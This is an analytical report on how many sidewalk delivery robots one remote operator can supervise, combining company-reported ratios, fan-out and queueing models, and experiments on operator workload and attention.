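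Rojas calls these "hard figures" on how often humans step in, but a reduction of a third does not give the rate. It could be a fall from three interventions an hour to two, or from three a day to two. The effect on the ratio also depends on whether Serve counts interventions per hour or per kilometre. If each robot needs a third less help per hour, an operator can cover one and a half times as many robots for the same amount of work. But suppose the reduction is per kilometre and the robots also cover 50% more ground in an hour. Each robot would then need just as many interventions per hour as before, because

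$$\frac{2}{3} \times 1.5 = 1$$

Serve would still gain, since each intervention would support more deliveries, but the operator could not supervise more robots. This is an extreme case, because the speed increase applied only to crowded places.

Starship has given much more information about its size than about its operators. According to 전, it has made more than ten million deliveries and works in about 300 locations. Any picture of the industry therefore depends heavily on P13's estimate of seven robots per operator, which is weak evidence and at least a year and a half old. If all 3,000 of Starship's robots were in service at once, the company would need about 430 operators on duty at seven robots each, but only 150 at 20 robots each.

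The available descriptions of Coco and Kiwibot, another delivery robot company, cover what their operators do but not how many there are. Alliance of CEOs' *Serve Robotics' new autonomous sidewalk delivery robots don't require human assist* describes both companies as relying on remote operators to monitor deliveries and take over driving when a robot stops or needs help. That account dates from the 2022 launch of an earlier Serve robot, so it may be out of date. Coco's executives have since said they aim to have one operator oversee ten or more robots.

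### Earlier promises and what followed

In January 2022, Serve announced that its new robots had made commercial deliveries at Level 4 (Robotics 24/7, *Serve Robotics Launches Level 4 Autonomous Robots for Sidewalk Deliveries*, 2022). On the standard scale of driving automation, a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within a defined area or set of conditions, without relying on a person to take over. Serve's press release went further, saying the robots could "operate routinely without human intervention". If that were literally true, operators would have hardly anything to do, and the teleoperation ratio would be almost irrelevant.

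The details in Alliance of CEOs were more modest. The robots could complete some deliveries without a human in the loop, but only in certain mapped areas. There, Serve would use neither remote operators to assist the robots nor staff to walk behind them. The company argued that a robot that depends on remote control for its safety needs a mobile network that never fails. The argument is sound, because a robot can lose its connection in the middle of a road.

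Nearly five years later, Serve still employs remote supervisors and presents a one-third cut in interventions as an achievement. That does not make the 2022 announcement false, because a robot can brake and avoid people without help and still need someone to find a way round a building site. But Serve said in its 2022 press release that the robots could rely on their onboard systems to operate safely, and its website now lists remote operators among its safety measures. At the least, human help has remained a normal part of the service for longer than the phrase "without human intervention" suggested.

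The most ambitious figure in the Haifa interviews, up to 100 simultaneous tasks per operator, was also a goal, which the interviewee's company hoped to reach by restricting operators to high-level decisions. Baemin's change to assigned tasks follows the same idea, and its current figure is near the lower end of the 10 to 100 range. Baemin went from three robots per operator to 20 in under two years, and that fast progress makes higher ratios more believable than they were in 2025. But it happened in one neighbourhood, where the robots travel the same streets repeatedly and hand over goods on the ground floor. The company is now looking at deliveries to individual flats. Robots would need help with lifts and locked doors, so the ratio could fall again.

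### Why robotaxis are an imperfect comparison

Waymo's ratio of one agent to roughly 43 cars is about twice Baemin's, but it is based on the whole fleet. If half of Waymo's cars were in service at a given moment, each agent would have about 21 active cars, almost the same as Baemin's ratio.

The jobs also differ, because Waymo's agents respond to requests from cars that drive themselves, while many delivery robot operators have to drive the robots remotely as well as answer requests. A robotaxi passenger can often close a door or explain what is happening outside, but a delivery robot travels alone among people who may block it or tip it over. Delivery robots also have cheaper equipment. One of the Haifa interviewees said companies fit as few sensors as possible once they start commercial service.

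Another difference makes the robotaxi agent's job harder. A car that stops in a traffic lane can hold up a whole street, whereas a robot waiting on a wide pavement is usually only a nuisance. Waymo also has dozens of agents on duty, so others may be free when one is busy. If Baemin has only one operator on duty, a second robot that needs help has to wait. Waymo's ratio shows that a company can run a large driverless service with far fewer remote staff than vehicles, but not that one person can look after 43 delivery robots.

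### The reported ratios compared

The table lists each figure with the meaning that best fits it. Waymo's ratio is calculated from its published numbers of agents and cars.

| Fleet | Date | Ratio | Meaning of the ratio | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company | Until shortly before the interview, published in 2025 | One operator to 1 robot | Not stated, possibly robots under tele-driving | Interviewee P14, about their own company, in *Navigating the Last Mile* |
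| Delivery robots in general | Published in 2025 | One operator to about 3 robots | Not stated | Interviewee P13's estimate, in *Navigating the Last Mile* |
| Starship | Published in 2025 | One operator to about 7 robots | Not stated, possibly robots on call | Interviewee P13's estimate of another company, in *Navigating the Last Mile* |
| Baemin | February 2025 | One operator to 2 or 3 robots | Robots watched continuously | Woowa Brothers, in 변 |
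| Baemin | April 2026 | One operator to 10 or more robots | Not stated | Woowa Brothers, in 변 |
| Baemin | December 2026 | One operator to more than 20 robots | Robots on call, equal to the whole fleet | Woowa Brothers, in Lee and 변 |
| Serve | Annual report for 2025 | One supervisor to "several" deliveries | Deliveries under way | The company |
| Coco | Goal, not a current figure | One operator to 10 or more robots | Not stated | The company's executives |
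| Waymo robotaxis | February 2026 | One agent to about 43 cars | Whole fleet | Calculated from the company's figures |

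## What sets the number of robots one person can serve?

An operator can serve more robots if each one runs longer between interventions, or if each intervention takes less time. A simple formula from robotics research uses these two times to calculate a maximum number of robots. The real number is lower because several robots can need help at the same time.

### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a robot runs acceptably without human attention. Service time is how long one intervention occupies the operator, including the time needed to understand the scene. If each robot runs for 20 minutes between one-minute interventions, the operator can help 20 others before the first one needs help again. In theory, one operator can therefore serve 21 robots.

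That number is the fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working effectively at the same time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give it as

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

where $NT$ is neglect time and $IT$ is interaction time, their name for service time. The fraction counts the other robots that fit into one robot's neglect time, and the 1 adds the robot itself.

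A year earlier, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, had proposed a slightly different version:

$$FO = \frac{AT}{IT}, \qquad AT = O \times IT + NT$$

Here $AT$ is activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and $O$ is the share of the interaction during which the robot is active. A tele-driven robot moves while the operator steers, so $O$ is 1 and the two formulas agree. If a robot stands still until the operator presses "go", $O$ is 0 and the second formula gives a fan-out of 20 instead of 21. The operator does the same work, but the second formula doesn't count the robot that is standing still.

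Neglect time depends partly on theSstandard of performance required. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher standard shortens neglect time, so one person can serve fewer robots. Neglect time also depends on the robots' surroundings and speed. Olsen and Wood had people race to find targets in a simulated maze with 18 robots available. When the robots planned their own way round nearby obstacles, each person kept an average of 5.1 moving at an obstacle density of 35%, and 9.1 at 22%. In another race, tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut the average from 2.5 to 0.9, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner.

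Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, working out its situation, deciding what to do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command took up only a minor part of that time, so a one-tap "go" button saves less time than it seems to.

### Why fan-out is an upper bound

The formula assumes that requests never overlap. In the example, an operator with 21 robots has no spare time, so each robot would have to stop exactly when the operator finished with another. If two robots stop together, one has to wait.

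Even with careful planning, one operator cannot serve as many robots as the formula's limit. In *Attention and Communication*, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) simulated vehicles that needed an operator's full attention on certain stretches of road, such as roundabouts. When those stretches made up 30% of the route, the formula predicted a fan-out of 3.3. The simulation staggered the vehicles so that no two needed the operator at once, and achieved a fan-out of 2.8 on varied routes and 2.3 when all the vehicles took the same route. A delivery company has a harder problem because it does not know in advance when a robot will need help, for example because someone has put a cone in front of it.

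People also intervene before they have to. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run alone until they got stuck, but this gave times that were too long. Videotapes showed people redirecting robots early because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to get round a small obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run alone from how long a person believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out formulas both gave numbers that were too high.

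### One operator and a queue of robots

Queueing theory can estimate how often requests collide. The relevant model comes from factories, where a single mechanic repairs several machines that break down from time to time. In the delivery version, each robot works until it requests help, joins a queue if the operator is busy, gets its intervention and goes back to work. The model needs five symbols:

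- $N$ is the number of robots on call to the operator.
- $\lambda$ is the rate at which a working robot requests help. One request every 20 minutes is a rate of 0.05 per minute.
- $\mu$ is the rate at which a busy operator completes interventions. If each takes one minute on average, the rate is 1 per minute.
- $U$ is utilisation, the share of working time the operator spends on interventions.
- $W$ is the mean wait between a robot's request and the start of its intervention.

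The standard version also assumes both times are exponentially distributed. For requests, this means a robot is equally likely to stop in the next minute whether it has just set off or has been running for an hour. For interventions, it means most are short and a few are long. With a mean of one minute, 63% finish within a minute and 5% last more than three.

As Sztrik (2016), in *Basic Queueing Theory*, shows, the share of time in which no robot needs help is

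$$P_0 = \frac{1}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-k)!}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)^k}$$

and the operator is busy the rest of the time, so $U = 1 - P_0$. Each term in the sum is the likelihood that exactly $k$ robots need help, relative to the likelihood that none do. For five robots the terms are 1, 0.25, 0.05, 0.0075 and two very small ones, which add up to 1.308. Dividing 1 by 1.308 gives 0.764, so the operator is free 76.4% of the time and busy 23.6%.

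The mean wait follows from counting interventions. A robot's full cycle consists of working for $1/\lambda$ minutes, waiting for $W$ and receiving help for $1/\mu$. With $N$ robots, the number of interventions per minute is $N$ divided by the length of that cycle. It must also equal $\mu U$, the number the operator completes. Rearranging gives

$$W = \frac{N}{\mu U} - \frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\mu}$$

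For five robots, this is 5 / 0.2356 − 20 − 1 = 0.22 minutes, or 13 seconds. The table gives the results for five, ten and 20 robots, including the chance that a robot has to wait because at least one other robot already needs the operator.

| Robots | Utilisation | Mean wait | Chance of any wait | Chance of waiting over 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 13 seconds | 19% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 46% | 39 seconds | 42% | 5.9% |
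| 20 | 84% | 167 seconds | 81% | 37% |

Going from five robots to ten doubles the operator's work and triples the mean wait. Going from ten to 20 less than doubles the work but more than quadruples the wait. The operator's utilisation stays below 100% only because robots in the queue cannot make new requests. With 20 robots, about three are standing still at any moment, waiting or being helped. The fan-out formula gives a limit of 21 robots with the same two times as inputs, so a company that followed it would have robots queueing for most of the day.

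Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting to the formula:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

Their $WT$ combines the time a vehicle spends in the queue with the time before the operator notices that it needs help. In the delivery example, counting only the average time in the queue lowers the limit from 21 robots to 11. With 11 robots, the mean wait is 46 seconds and the formula gives a limit of 12, but adding a twelfth robot raises the wait to 53 seconds, which lowers the limit to 11.

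A robot can wait longer for its operator to notice a problem than for the operator to finish helping other robots. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, each person supervised four military drones with timed targets. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67% when the calculation included waiting time, mainly because operators had lost track of what was happening. It fell by 36% even in a highly automated version, where operators stepped in only for exceptions. The drone task was very different from deliveries, so these percentages do not apply directly to delivery robots. Late noticing should delay a delivery robot less if it sends a clear alert, but could delay it more if the robot fails to detect that it is in trouble.

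### When the same ratio is easy or unworkable

The teleoperation ratio is of little use for estimating waits without the request rate and service time. The next table starts with the example's ten robots and varies those two inputs.

| Robots | Time between requests, per robot | Service time | Utilisation | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 46% | 39 seconds | 6% |
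| 10 | 40 minutes | 1 minute | 24% | 16 seconds | 2% |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 79% | 104 seconds | 22% |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 93% | 9.1 minutes | 74% |
| 10 | 40 minutes | 3 minutes | 65% | 3.4 minutes | 36% |
| 20 | 60 minutes | 1 minute | 33% | 26 seconds | 4% |

Halving the request rate makes ten robots about as easy to serve as five were before. At the original request rate, tripling the service time to three minutes makes ten robots unworkable, with an average wait of nine minutes. A three-minute service time is plausible for tele-driving, since Nickerson and Skiena cite a study of off-road driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds.

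The fifth row matters for companies whose software is improving, because better software is likely to eliminate the easy requests first, such as a stop at a clear crossing, and leave the operator with blocked pavements and crowds. If the number of requests halves but the average one takes three times as long, the operator has more work and the mean wait rises from 39 seconds to 3.4 minutes. So the fall in Baemin's interventions per delivery does not show how much its operator's workload has changed.

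In the last row, 20 robots are easier to serve than the ten in the first row, because each needs help only once an hour. Baemin's ratio of more than 20 robots per operator could therefore be comfortable, but it could also be comfortable at 3 p.m. and not at dinner time. If a busy evening doubled the request rate for ten robots, as in the third row, the mean wait would rise from 39 to 104 seconds, while the published ratio would stay the same.

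### Late meals and blocked crossings

In the queueing model, a three-minute wait counts the same wherever the robot stops. Outside a restaurant, that wait makes a 25-minute delivery about an eighth longer, but in the middle of a road it leaves the robot exposed to traffic and puts at risk any driver or cyclist who swerves around it.

The number of vehicles one operator can serve depends heavily on how much delay a company accepts, even when safety is not involved. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated remotely driven trucks in the Netherlands. Avoiding all delay required up to 0.6 operators per truck, or one operator for every 1.7 trucks. With a small delay, 0.4 operators per truck was feasible, or one for every 2.5 trucks.

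The mean wait is a poor guide to safety. With five robots per operator, the mean is 13 seconds, but 81% of requests get an immediate answer and the other 19% wait more than a minute on average. Adding robots also increases the frequency of long waits faster than it increases the mean. With five robots, a robot waits more than three minutes about once every five hours. With ten, this happens every 36 minutes, eight times as often, although the mean wait only triples. With 20, it happens every three minutes.

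Most of those robots will be standing somewhere harmless. Suppose that one request in 100 comes from a robot that has stopped in a road, and that operators answer requests in order. In a fleet of 100 robots, a robot would wait in a road for more than three minutes about once every 25 hours with five robots per operator, every six hours with ten, and every hour with 20. The 1% is invented, and a company with good crossing software might have a far lower figure, but the relative frequency of these waits at the three ratios would stay the same.

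The number of robots one person can serve therefore depends on the standard the company sets. The next table applies five standards to the original example, in which each robot requests help every 20 minutes and each request takes one minute to serve.

| Standard | Most robots per operator |
|---|---|
| The fan-out formula | 21 |
| Operator busy no more than 70% of the time | 15 |
| Mean wait under one minute | 12 |
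| No more than 5% of requests wait over 3 minutes | 9 |
| No more than 1% of requests wait over 3 minutes | 4 |

The 70% limit comes from several earlier studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell, in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Three minutes is far too long for a robot to wait in traffic. With five robots per operator, 12% of requests would go unanswered for more than 30 seconds, rising to 30% with ten. The intervention then takes additional time. Assigning fewer robots to each operator makes such waits rarer, but a shared operator still cannot respond fast enough to be the main protection for a robot in a road.

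### Where the model is too optimistic

The assumption of exponential times matters less for running times, meaning how long a robot runs before it needs help, than for service times. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a short derivation of the model, notes that the distribution of running times doesn't affect the share of time the operator is busy, as long as their average is right. For service times, if nine interventions in ten take ten seconds and the tenth takes eight and a half minutes, the average is still one minute, but the long ones take up 85% of the operator's busy time. A robot that finds the operator busy will therefore probably have arrived during a long one. The average wait for the current intervention to end is about 3.6 minutes, compared with one minute in the original example. Delivery robots plausibly need a mix of quick taps and long spells of tele-driving, so the waits in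 the tables may be too short.

The model also assumes that robots get stuck independently. When snow or a network failure stops many at once, the average request rate no longer predicts how many operators are needed. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that about 19,000 remote operators could support every vehicle in the United States if each needed five minutes of help every 397 hours, but they could not cope if all of them needed help at the same time.

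Treating every request as equally urgent is easier to fix, because the control room can put robots in roads at the front of the queue. This does not give the operator any more time. Sztrik gives an example with three identical machines, each of which works 57% of the time when the mechanic repairs them in order of breakdown. If the mechanic interrupts any other repair to fix the first machine, and puts the second ahead of the third, they work 70%, 58% and 44% of the time, so the total is unchanged. Setting priorities still makes sense for deliveries, since a few late meals matter less than one robot in a road. It fails if two robots are in roads at once, or if the operator cannot safely abandon the one being driven.

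The operator's speed also depends on the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich argue in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots rises, because the operator has more situations to remember. In one of Olsen and Wood's races, effort per interaction was about 40% higher when people kept 4.4 robots moving than when they kept 1.6 moving. If service time rose by 40% in the ten-robot example, the mean wait would more than double, from 39 to 86 seconds. Adding robots can eventually reduce the total work done, and Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) included this effect in their model of operator capacity in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*.

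Finally, in the model, the operator has nothing to do between requests. That fits a control room where robots call for help, but not one where the operator must also watch for problems the robots fail to report. If the operator looks at each robot for five seconds once a minute, watching five robots takes 42% of the operator's time. Interventions take another 24%, for a total of 66%, which is feasible. With ten robots, watching takes 83% and interventions 46%, for a total of 129%, so the operator would have to skip some checks. Even if the operator skips none, a robot at walking pace travels 100 metres between checks.

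## How well do people perform when they supervise several robots?

In experiments, people can often keep more machines running than they can track. No published experiment appears to have tested one person supervising five to ten delivery robots. The closest evidence comes from studies of search robots, drones and automated road vehicles, almost all simulated.

### Search robots and the supposed limit of eight

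Researchers sometimes cite a limit of about eight robots per person. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) attributes this limit to maze races run by Olsen and Wood, but they did not find that performance levelled off at eight robots. Olsen and Wood drew a hypothetical curve in which extra robots help until the operator has no attention left, and explained why measuring it would be impractical. If the plateau could lie anywhere between four and 12 robots, they would have to test every number many times, and a realistic task can take hours.

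Instead, they always made 18 robots available, so the races could not show at what point another robot stops being useful.

Better evidence for a limit near eight comes from a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, which did vary the number of robots. In *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, Lewis and Sycara describe a simulated search for victims in a building full of furniture and rubble. Each of the 45 paid participants worked with four, eight and 12 robots. Fifteen did the whole job: plotting the robots' routes, watching their cameras and marking victims on a map. Another 15 only explored the building. The robots followed prepared routes for the last 15, who only controlled the cameras and marked victims, pausing a robot when they needed to.

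People who both drove the robots and searched the camera feeds for victims performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12 than with eight (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009, *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*). With each increase, their workload rose and their performance per robot fell. With 12 robots, they found only half as many victims as people whose robots drove themselves (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010, *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*). Yet they explored about as much of the building as people who only explored. Driving the robots seems to have left them too little attention for the cameras.

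Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues had already reported the same rise and fall in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008), and put the limit for direct control at eight to 12 robots. These papers come from one group and may share data, so they are best treated as a single result. Because the group tested only three team sizes, the true peak could lie anywhere between five and 11 robots.

Delivery robots drive themselves, so their operators have more in common with the participants who only watched the cameras. That group did better, but Lewis and Sycara found that its accuracy in marking victims still fell as the number of robots rose, even though nobody in it had to plan a route. To mark a victim accurately, participants had to work out where the robot was, which way it and its camera were facing, and how the picture matched the map.

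### Supervising five, ten and 15 drones

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots each supervised five, ten and 15 simulated drones that were inspecting buildings. The drones flew themselves while the pilots followed them on a miniature 3D model of the city, seen through a mixed reality headset. The pilots had seven minutes to cover as many inspection points as possible while responding to GPS failures and collision warnings. They could fly one drone by hand while the others carried on.

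The researchers measured situation awareness, which means knowing what is around a machine, understanding its significance and anticipating what is about to happen. They paused each run three times, hid the display and asked questions. Some were about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next. Others were about the drones themselves: how many had stopped, why, and how many more would probably stop within a minute. In the table, higher awareness scores are better, and the maximum is 1. The total in the last column is the average per drone multiplied by the number of drones.

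| Drones | Awareness of drones | Awareness of mission | Workload (1 to 10) | Points inspected per drone | Points inspected in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 4.2 | 39.6 | 198 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 5.8 | 38.2 | 382 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 6.3 | 32.1 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. Their figures support this for awareness of the mission, but not of the drones. When pilots went from five drones to ten, their awareness of the drones' condition fell by about a quarter. Each drone still inspected almost as many points, so a company that measured only completed work would have seen output nearly double and missed the drop in awareness.

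The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only six pilots and their scores varied widely. Larger fleets also had more GPS failures, so pilots had more stoppages to remember with ten drones, which made the same questions harder. The pilots had to answer from memory, whereas an operator at work can look at the status board.

Output per drone may have been lower at 15 mainly because the drones were running out of work, rather than because of limits on the operator's attention. The site had only 532 inspection points, and 15 drones covered about nine-tenths of them. Olsen and Wood saw the same effect in their maze, where people used fewer robots once few targets remained.

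The pilots changed their methods as the fleet grew. With five drones, they took manual control more often, and one described rearranging routes to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they left most of the work to the automation and reacted to alerts. Most of the professional pilots thought five drones was realistic for actual flights. One said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it" and that 15 was only for a simulator.

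Sudden changes in the number of machines seem to affect performance, separately from the number itself. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips, each with between four and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. But people did worse after the number rose by eight than they did at the same number without a sudden change, and slightly better after it fell by eight.

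Workload followed a different pattern. After a small decrease, people rated their workload as high as or higher than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the strain remained. Small increases had the opposite effect. A control room might therefore do better to hand over robots a few at a time than to give an operator eight more when a colleague takes a break. This suggestion is tentative because spotting a missing dot in a short clip is far simpler than understanding a street, and software can easily report that a robot has vanished.

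Some experiments involve many more robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* describes an online game in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots. A military field experiment in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) set out to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. These figures have little bearing on deliveries, because the players sent one command to all their robots at once and the military operator gave orders to groups. Delivery robots with different problems, such as a jammed lid and a blocked pavement, need separate attention.

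### When several vehicles ask for help at once

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when requests for help arrive together. In a simulation, 23 people with no experience of remote operation used a mouse to guide automated cars through motorway roadworks that the cars could not pass without help. One to four requests arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them all. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, so this was tele-assistance rather than tele-driving.

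Each participant tried three methods of guiding the cars. In path planning, the car suggested up to three routes and the participant chose one. In waypoint guidance, the participant clicked a series of points, which software joined up. In trajectory guidance, the participant drew the route by dragging the mouse. At the standard zoom level, getting a car through took at least three inputs with path planning, seven with waypoint guidance and ten with trajectory guidance.

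With more requests, people missed more of them and left stopped cars waiting longer. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. People also steered less accurately than with one request. On the same stretch of road, their cars strayed 17% further from the middle of the lane with two requests, 34% further with three and 25% further with four.

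The method operators used to help the cars mattered almost as much as the number of requests. Average workload was 6.1 with path planning, 8.0 with waypoints and 9.7 with drawing. Missed requests also rose much faster with drawing, especially when operators had four cars to help.

Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate, and perhaps two, because they say satisfaction was highest at two. Their own figures seem to contradict that claim about satisfaction. They treat lower satisfaction scores as better when they compare the three methods, and on that scale two requests (0.47) would be less satisfying than one (−0.86). The case for a limit of three is stronger because it rests on missed requests and waiting times as well as opinions.

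A limit of three requests at once allows an operator to supervise more than three vehicles, because most vehicles do not need help at any given moment. In the earlier example, each robot asks for help every 20 minutes and an intervention lasts one minute. With these values, the queueing model also gives the share of time in which several robots need the operator at once, including the one the operator is already helping.

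| Robots per operator | Two or more need help | Four or more need help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% of the time | less than 0.1% |
| 10 | 19% | 2% |
| 20 | 68% | 40% |

With ten robots, the operator would have more than three requests at once for about 11 minutes of an eight-hour shift, probably at dinner time or in bad weather. With 20 robots that need help this often, the operator would regularly exceed the limit of three.

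Colley and colleagues also describe HAVOC, a project in which 15 people each monitored ten automated trucks. This is the closest published test to a fleet of ten ground vehicles. Participants had to assist in five events, two of which required driving a truck remotely with a steering wheel and pedals. They complained that they lacked the information to control the truck well, wanted a 360-degree view around it, and were unsure when it could resume driving itself. Since everyone monitored ten trucks, the project could not show whether people would have coped better with five.

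How demanding supervision is depends on the situation as well as the number of vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had people monitor automated ground vehicles and aircraft for hazards. In every condition, workload correlated with the demands of the situation. Supervising ten robots on a quiet campus could therefore be less work than supervising three in a crowd.

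### Why people lose track of robots

An operator who turns to a different robot has to find out where it is, what it was doing and what went wrong. This takes time in every intervention, and probably more time when the operator did not choose the route. In a second experiment by Lewis and Sycara, people working in pairs found more victims, and marked them more accurately, when software planned the robots' routes. But the timing of their actions suggested that they knew slightly less about where each robot was and which way it was facing. Delivery robot operators usually have to work out from the screen where a robot is going, because they did not plot its route.

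Staying with one robot for too long is also risky. In earlier search experiments by the same group, people who switched between robots more often found more victims. Lewis and Sycara suspected that those who switched less were missing victims on one camera while they attended to another robot. But operators must read the scene again each time they switch, so they have to weigh that effort against the risk of missing events elsewhere. Adding robots makes this conflict worse. Nickerson and Skiena doubted that an operator could monitor other vehicles at all while driving one remotely.

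*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) summarizes four things that influence where an operator looks: how much a picture stands out, how likely something is to happen there, how much it would matter, and how much effort it takes to look. An operator has little reason to look at a robot that has caused no trouble all day, and may be slow to notice if it then gets into difficulty without raising an alert.

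Zhou and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched two robots on six video feeds, then asked them why they had shifted their gaze. Gaze patterns differed from person to person, so a screen layout that suits one operator may distract another. Researchers are still studying attention with two robots, which suggests they know little about attention with ten.

Operators can also trust a robot too much. Lewis and Sycara distinguish complacency from automation bias. A complacent operator checks a reliable robot too seldom, or looks straight at a fault without registering it. An operator with automation bias notices the evidence but assumes the robot is right. Suppose a robot reports that a crossing is clear and requests permission to go. After approving a hundred such requests without trouble, an operator may tap "go" with barely a glance, or see an approaching cyclist and assume the robot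 has detected the cyclist too.

This affects how much we can rely on the good path-planning results in *Introducing ROADS*. The software always offered at least one suitable route, so participants never had to reject every suggestion. A real robot will sometimes suggest only bad routes. Path planning lets people help the most vehicles, but it may also be the method that most encourages them to stop checking the suggestions.

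People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This decline is harder to avoid with better robots, because they need help less often. An operator who gets two one-minute requests an hour spends 97% of the time waiting. An alarm can bring the operator's attention back, but a robot that brushes against someone without detecting the contact raises no alarm.

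The experiments with drones and cars show little about how people respond when they aren't expecting a problem, because all the participants knew that something was about to happen. GPS failures and other problems interrupted the drone pilots repeatedly within seven minutes, and the participants in *Introducing ROADS* had requests waiting from the start.

Overloaded people start to leave decisions to the machines. Nickerson and Skiena point out the irony that a complicated situation calls for human judgement, but the machine may end up deciding if the situation also overloads the operator. The pilots in *FleetScape* handed more control to 15 drones because the pilots had no attention to spare, not because the drones had become more capable. A delivery robot operator with four open requests may likewise approve a crossing to get to the next request.

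Fatigue probably makes all of this worse, but the experiments hardly measure it, so how well someone supervises ten robots in the seventh hour of a shift remains unknown. Each run in *FleetScape* lasted seven minutes, not counting the pauses, and each trial in *Introducing ROADS* lasted two minutes. Nobody in Olsen and Wood's study worked for more than two hours. Colley and colleagues say that their results apply to "alert and refreshed" operators. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that performance improves as a swarm grows and then declines as operators tire.

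### Too much work and too little

Both problems depend on the operator's utilisation. When it is very high, the operator has no time to check on the fleet, think ahead or recover from a mistake. The operator's attention drifts when utilisation is very low, so they have lost track of what the robots are doing by the time the next request arrives. Performance should therefore be best between these extremes.

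The often quoted 70% ceiling on operators' busy time is less firmly established than its frequent use suggests. Cummings and Mitchell took it from earlier studies and applied it to drones. None of the experiments with search robots, drones or cars described above tested it, because they varied the number of machines or requests rather than the share of time the operator was busy. It is reasonable to infer that operators need a good deal of free time, but not that 70% is a precise boundary between safe and dangerous workloads.

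The number of robots the 70% ceiling allows also depends on what counts as work. In the earlier example, the limit is 15 robots if the operator only answers requests, but five if the operator must also check each robot for five seconds every minute. A sixth robot would bring the workload to 78% of the operator's time. A company that uses the 70% ceiling without counting monitoring could therefore give its operators three times as many robots as they can handle.

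Staying below the ceiling does not guarantee a quick response either. With 15 robots in the example, the operator is busy 67% of the time and might find that comfortable, but a robot waits 83 seconds on average, possibly while standing in a road.

There is no comparable figure for the lowest acceptable utilisation. Hunt and colleagues note that too little work may harm engagement and vigilance, and cite a drone-control experiment in which people did better with a varying workload than a constant one. Some variation may therefore help, though probably not swings from boredom to overload. An average can hide such swings, because an operator who is busy 10% of the time for four hours and 80% for the next four has a healthy-looking average of 45%.

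Adding robots to relieve boredom also saves money, but it makes two or more robots more likely to need help at once. In the example, going from five robots to ten makes this more than four times as common, and still leaves the operator well below 70%. Giving the operator other work in quiet periods, such as reviewing recordings of near misses, would avoid this problem, as long as the operator could drop it the moment a robot needed help.

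### From simulations to pavements

People may be able to supervise more delivery robots than the older experiments imply, because delivery robots seem to need less attention. Olsen and Wood's best robots kept moving for roughly five to nine times as long as it took to direct them. In the queueing example, a delivery robot runs for 20 times as long as an intervention lasts, and good ones may run for much longer. The search participants who struggled with 12 robots were plotting every route by hand, which operators of delivery robots rarely have to do. Wang, Hsu and colleagues note that operators have managed from three to 12 robots, depending on the task and on how much the robots could do alone.

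Trained staff should also be faster than novices, but training may make them more cautious. In *FleetScape*, the people who preferred 15 drones were amateurs, while licensed pilots favoured five or ten. Studies have not yet established how expertise affects the supervision of fleets. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), operators with different levels of experience each watched only one simulated robot and could intervene only once per mission.

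Motivation may matter as much as skill. Some of Olsen and Wood's first student participants put in so little effort that they distorted the results. People kept far more robots moving when the researchers organized races with cash prizes, and the published averages come from those races. These averages are probably too high for ordinary work, because a delivery robot operator near the end of a long evening may be more like the bored students than the racers.

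Simulations also leave out much of what makes remote operation difficult. Olsen and Wood's robots never crashed, and the researchers thought people trusted these robots more than they would have trusted real ones. Colley and colleagues deliberately left out latency to test each control method fairly. Seo, Young and Irani (2020), in *How are your robot friends doing?*, did use a real robot, which participants drove round obstacles in another room. Participants also kept track of the battery, connection, damage and messages of other robots, but there were only one or two of these, shown on the screen as simple icons.

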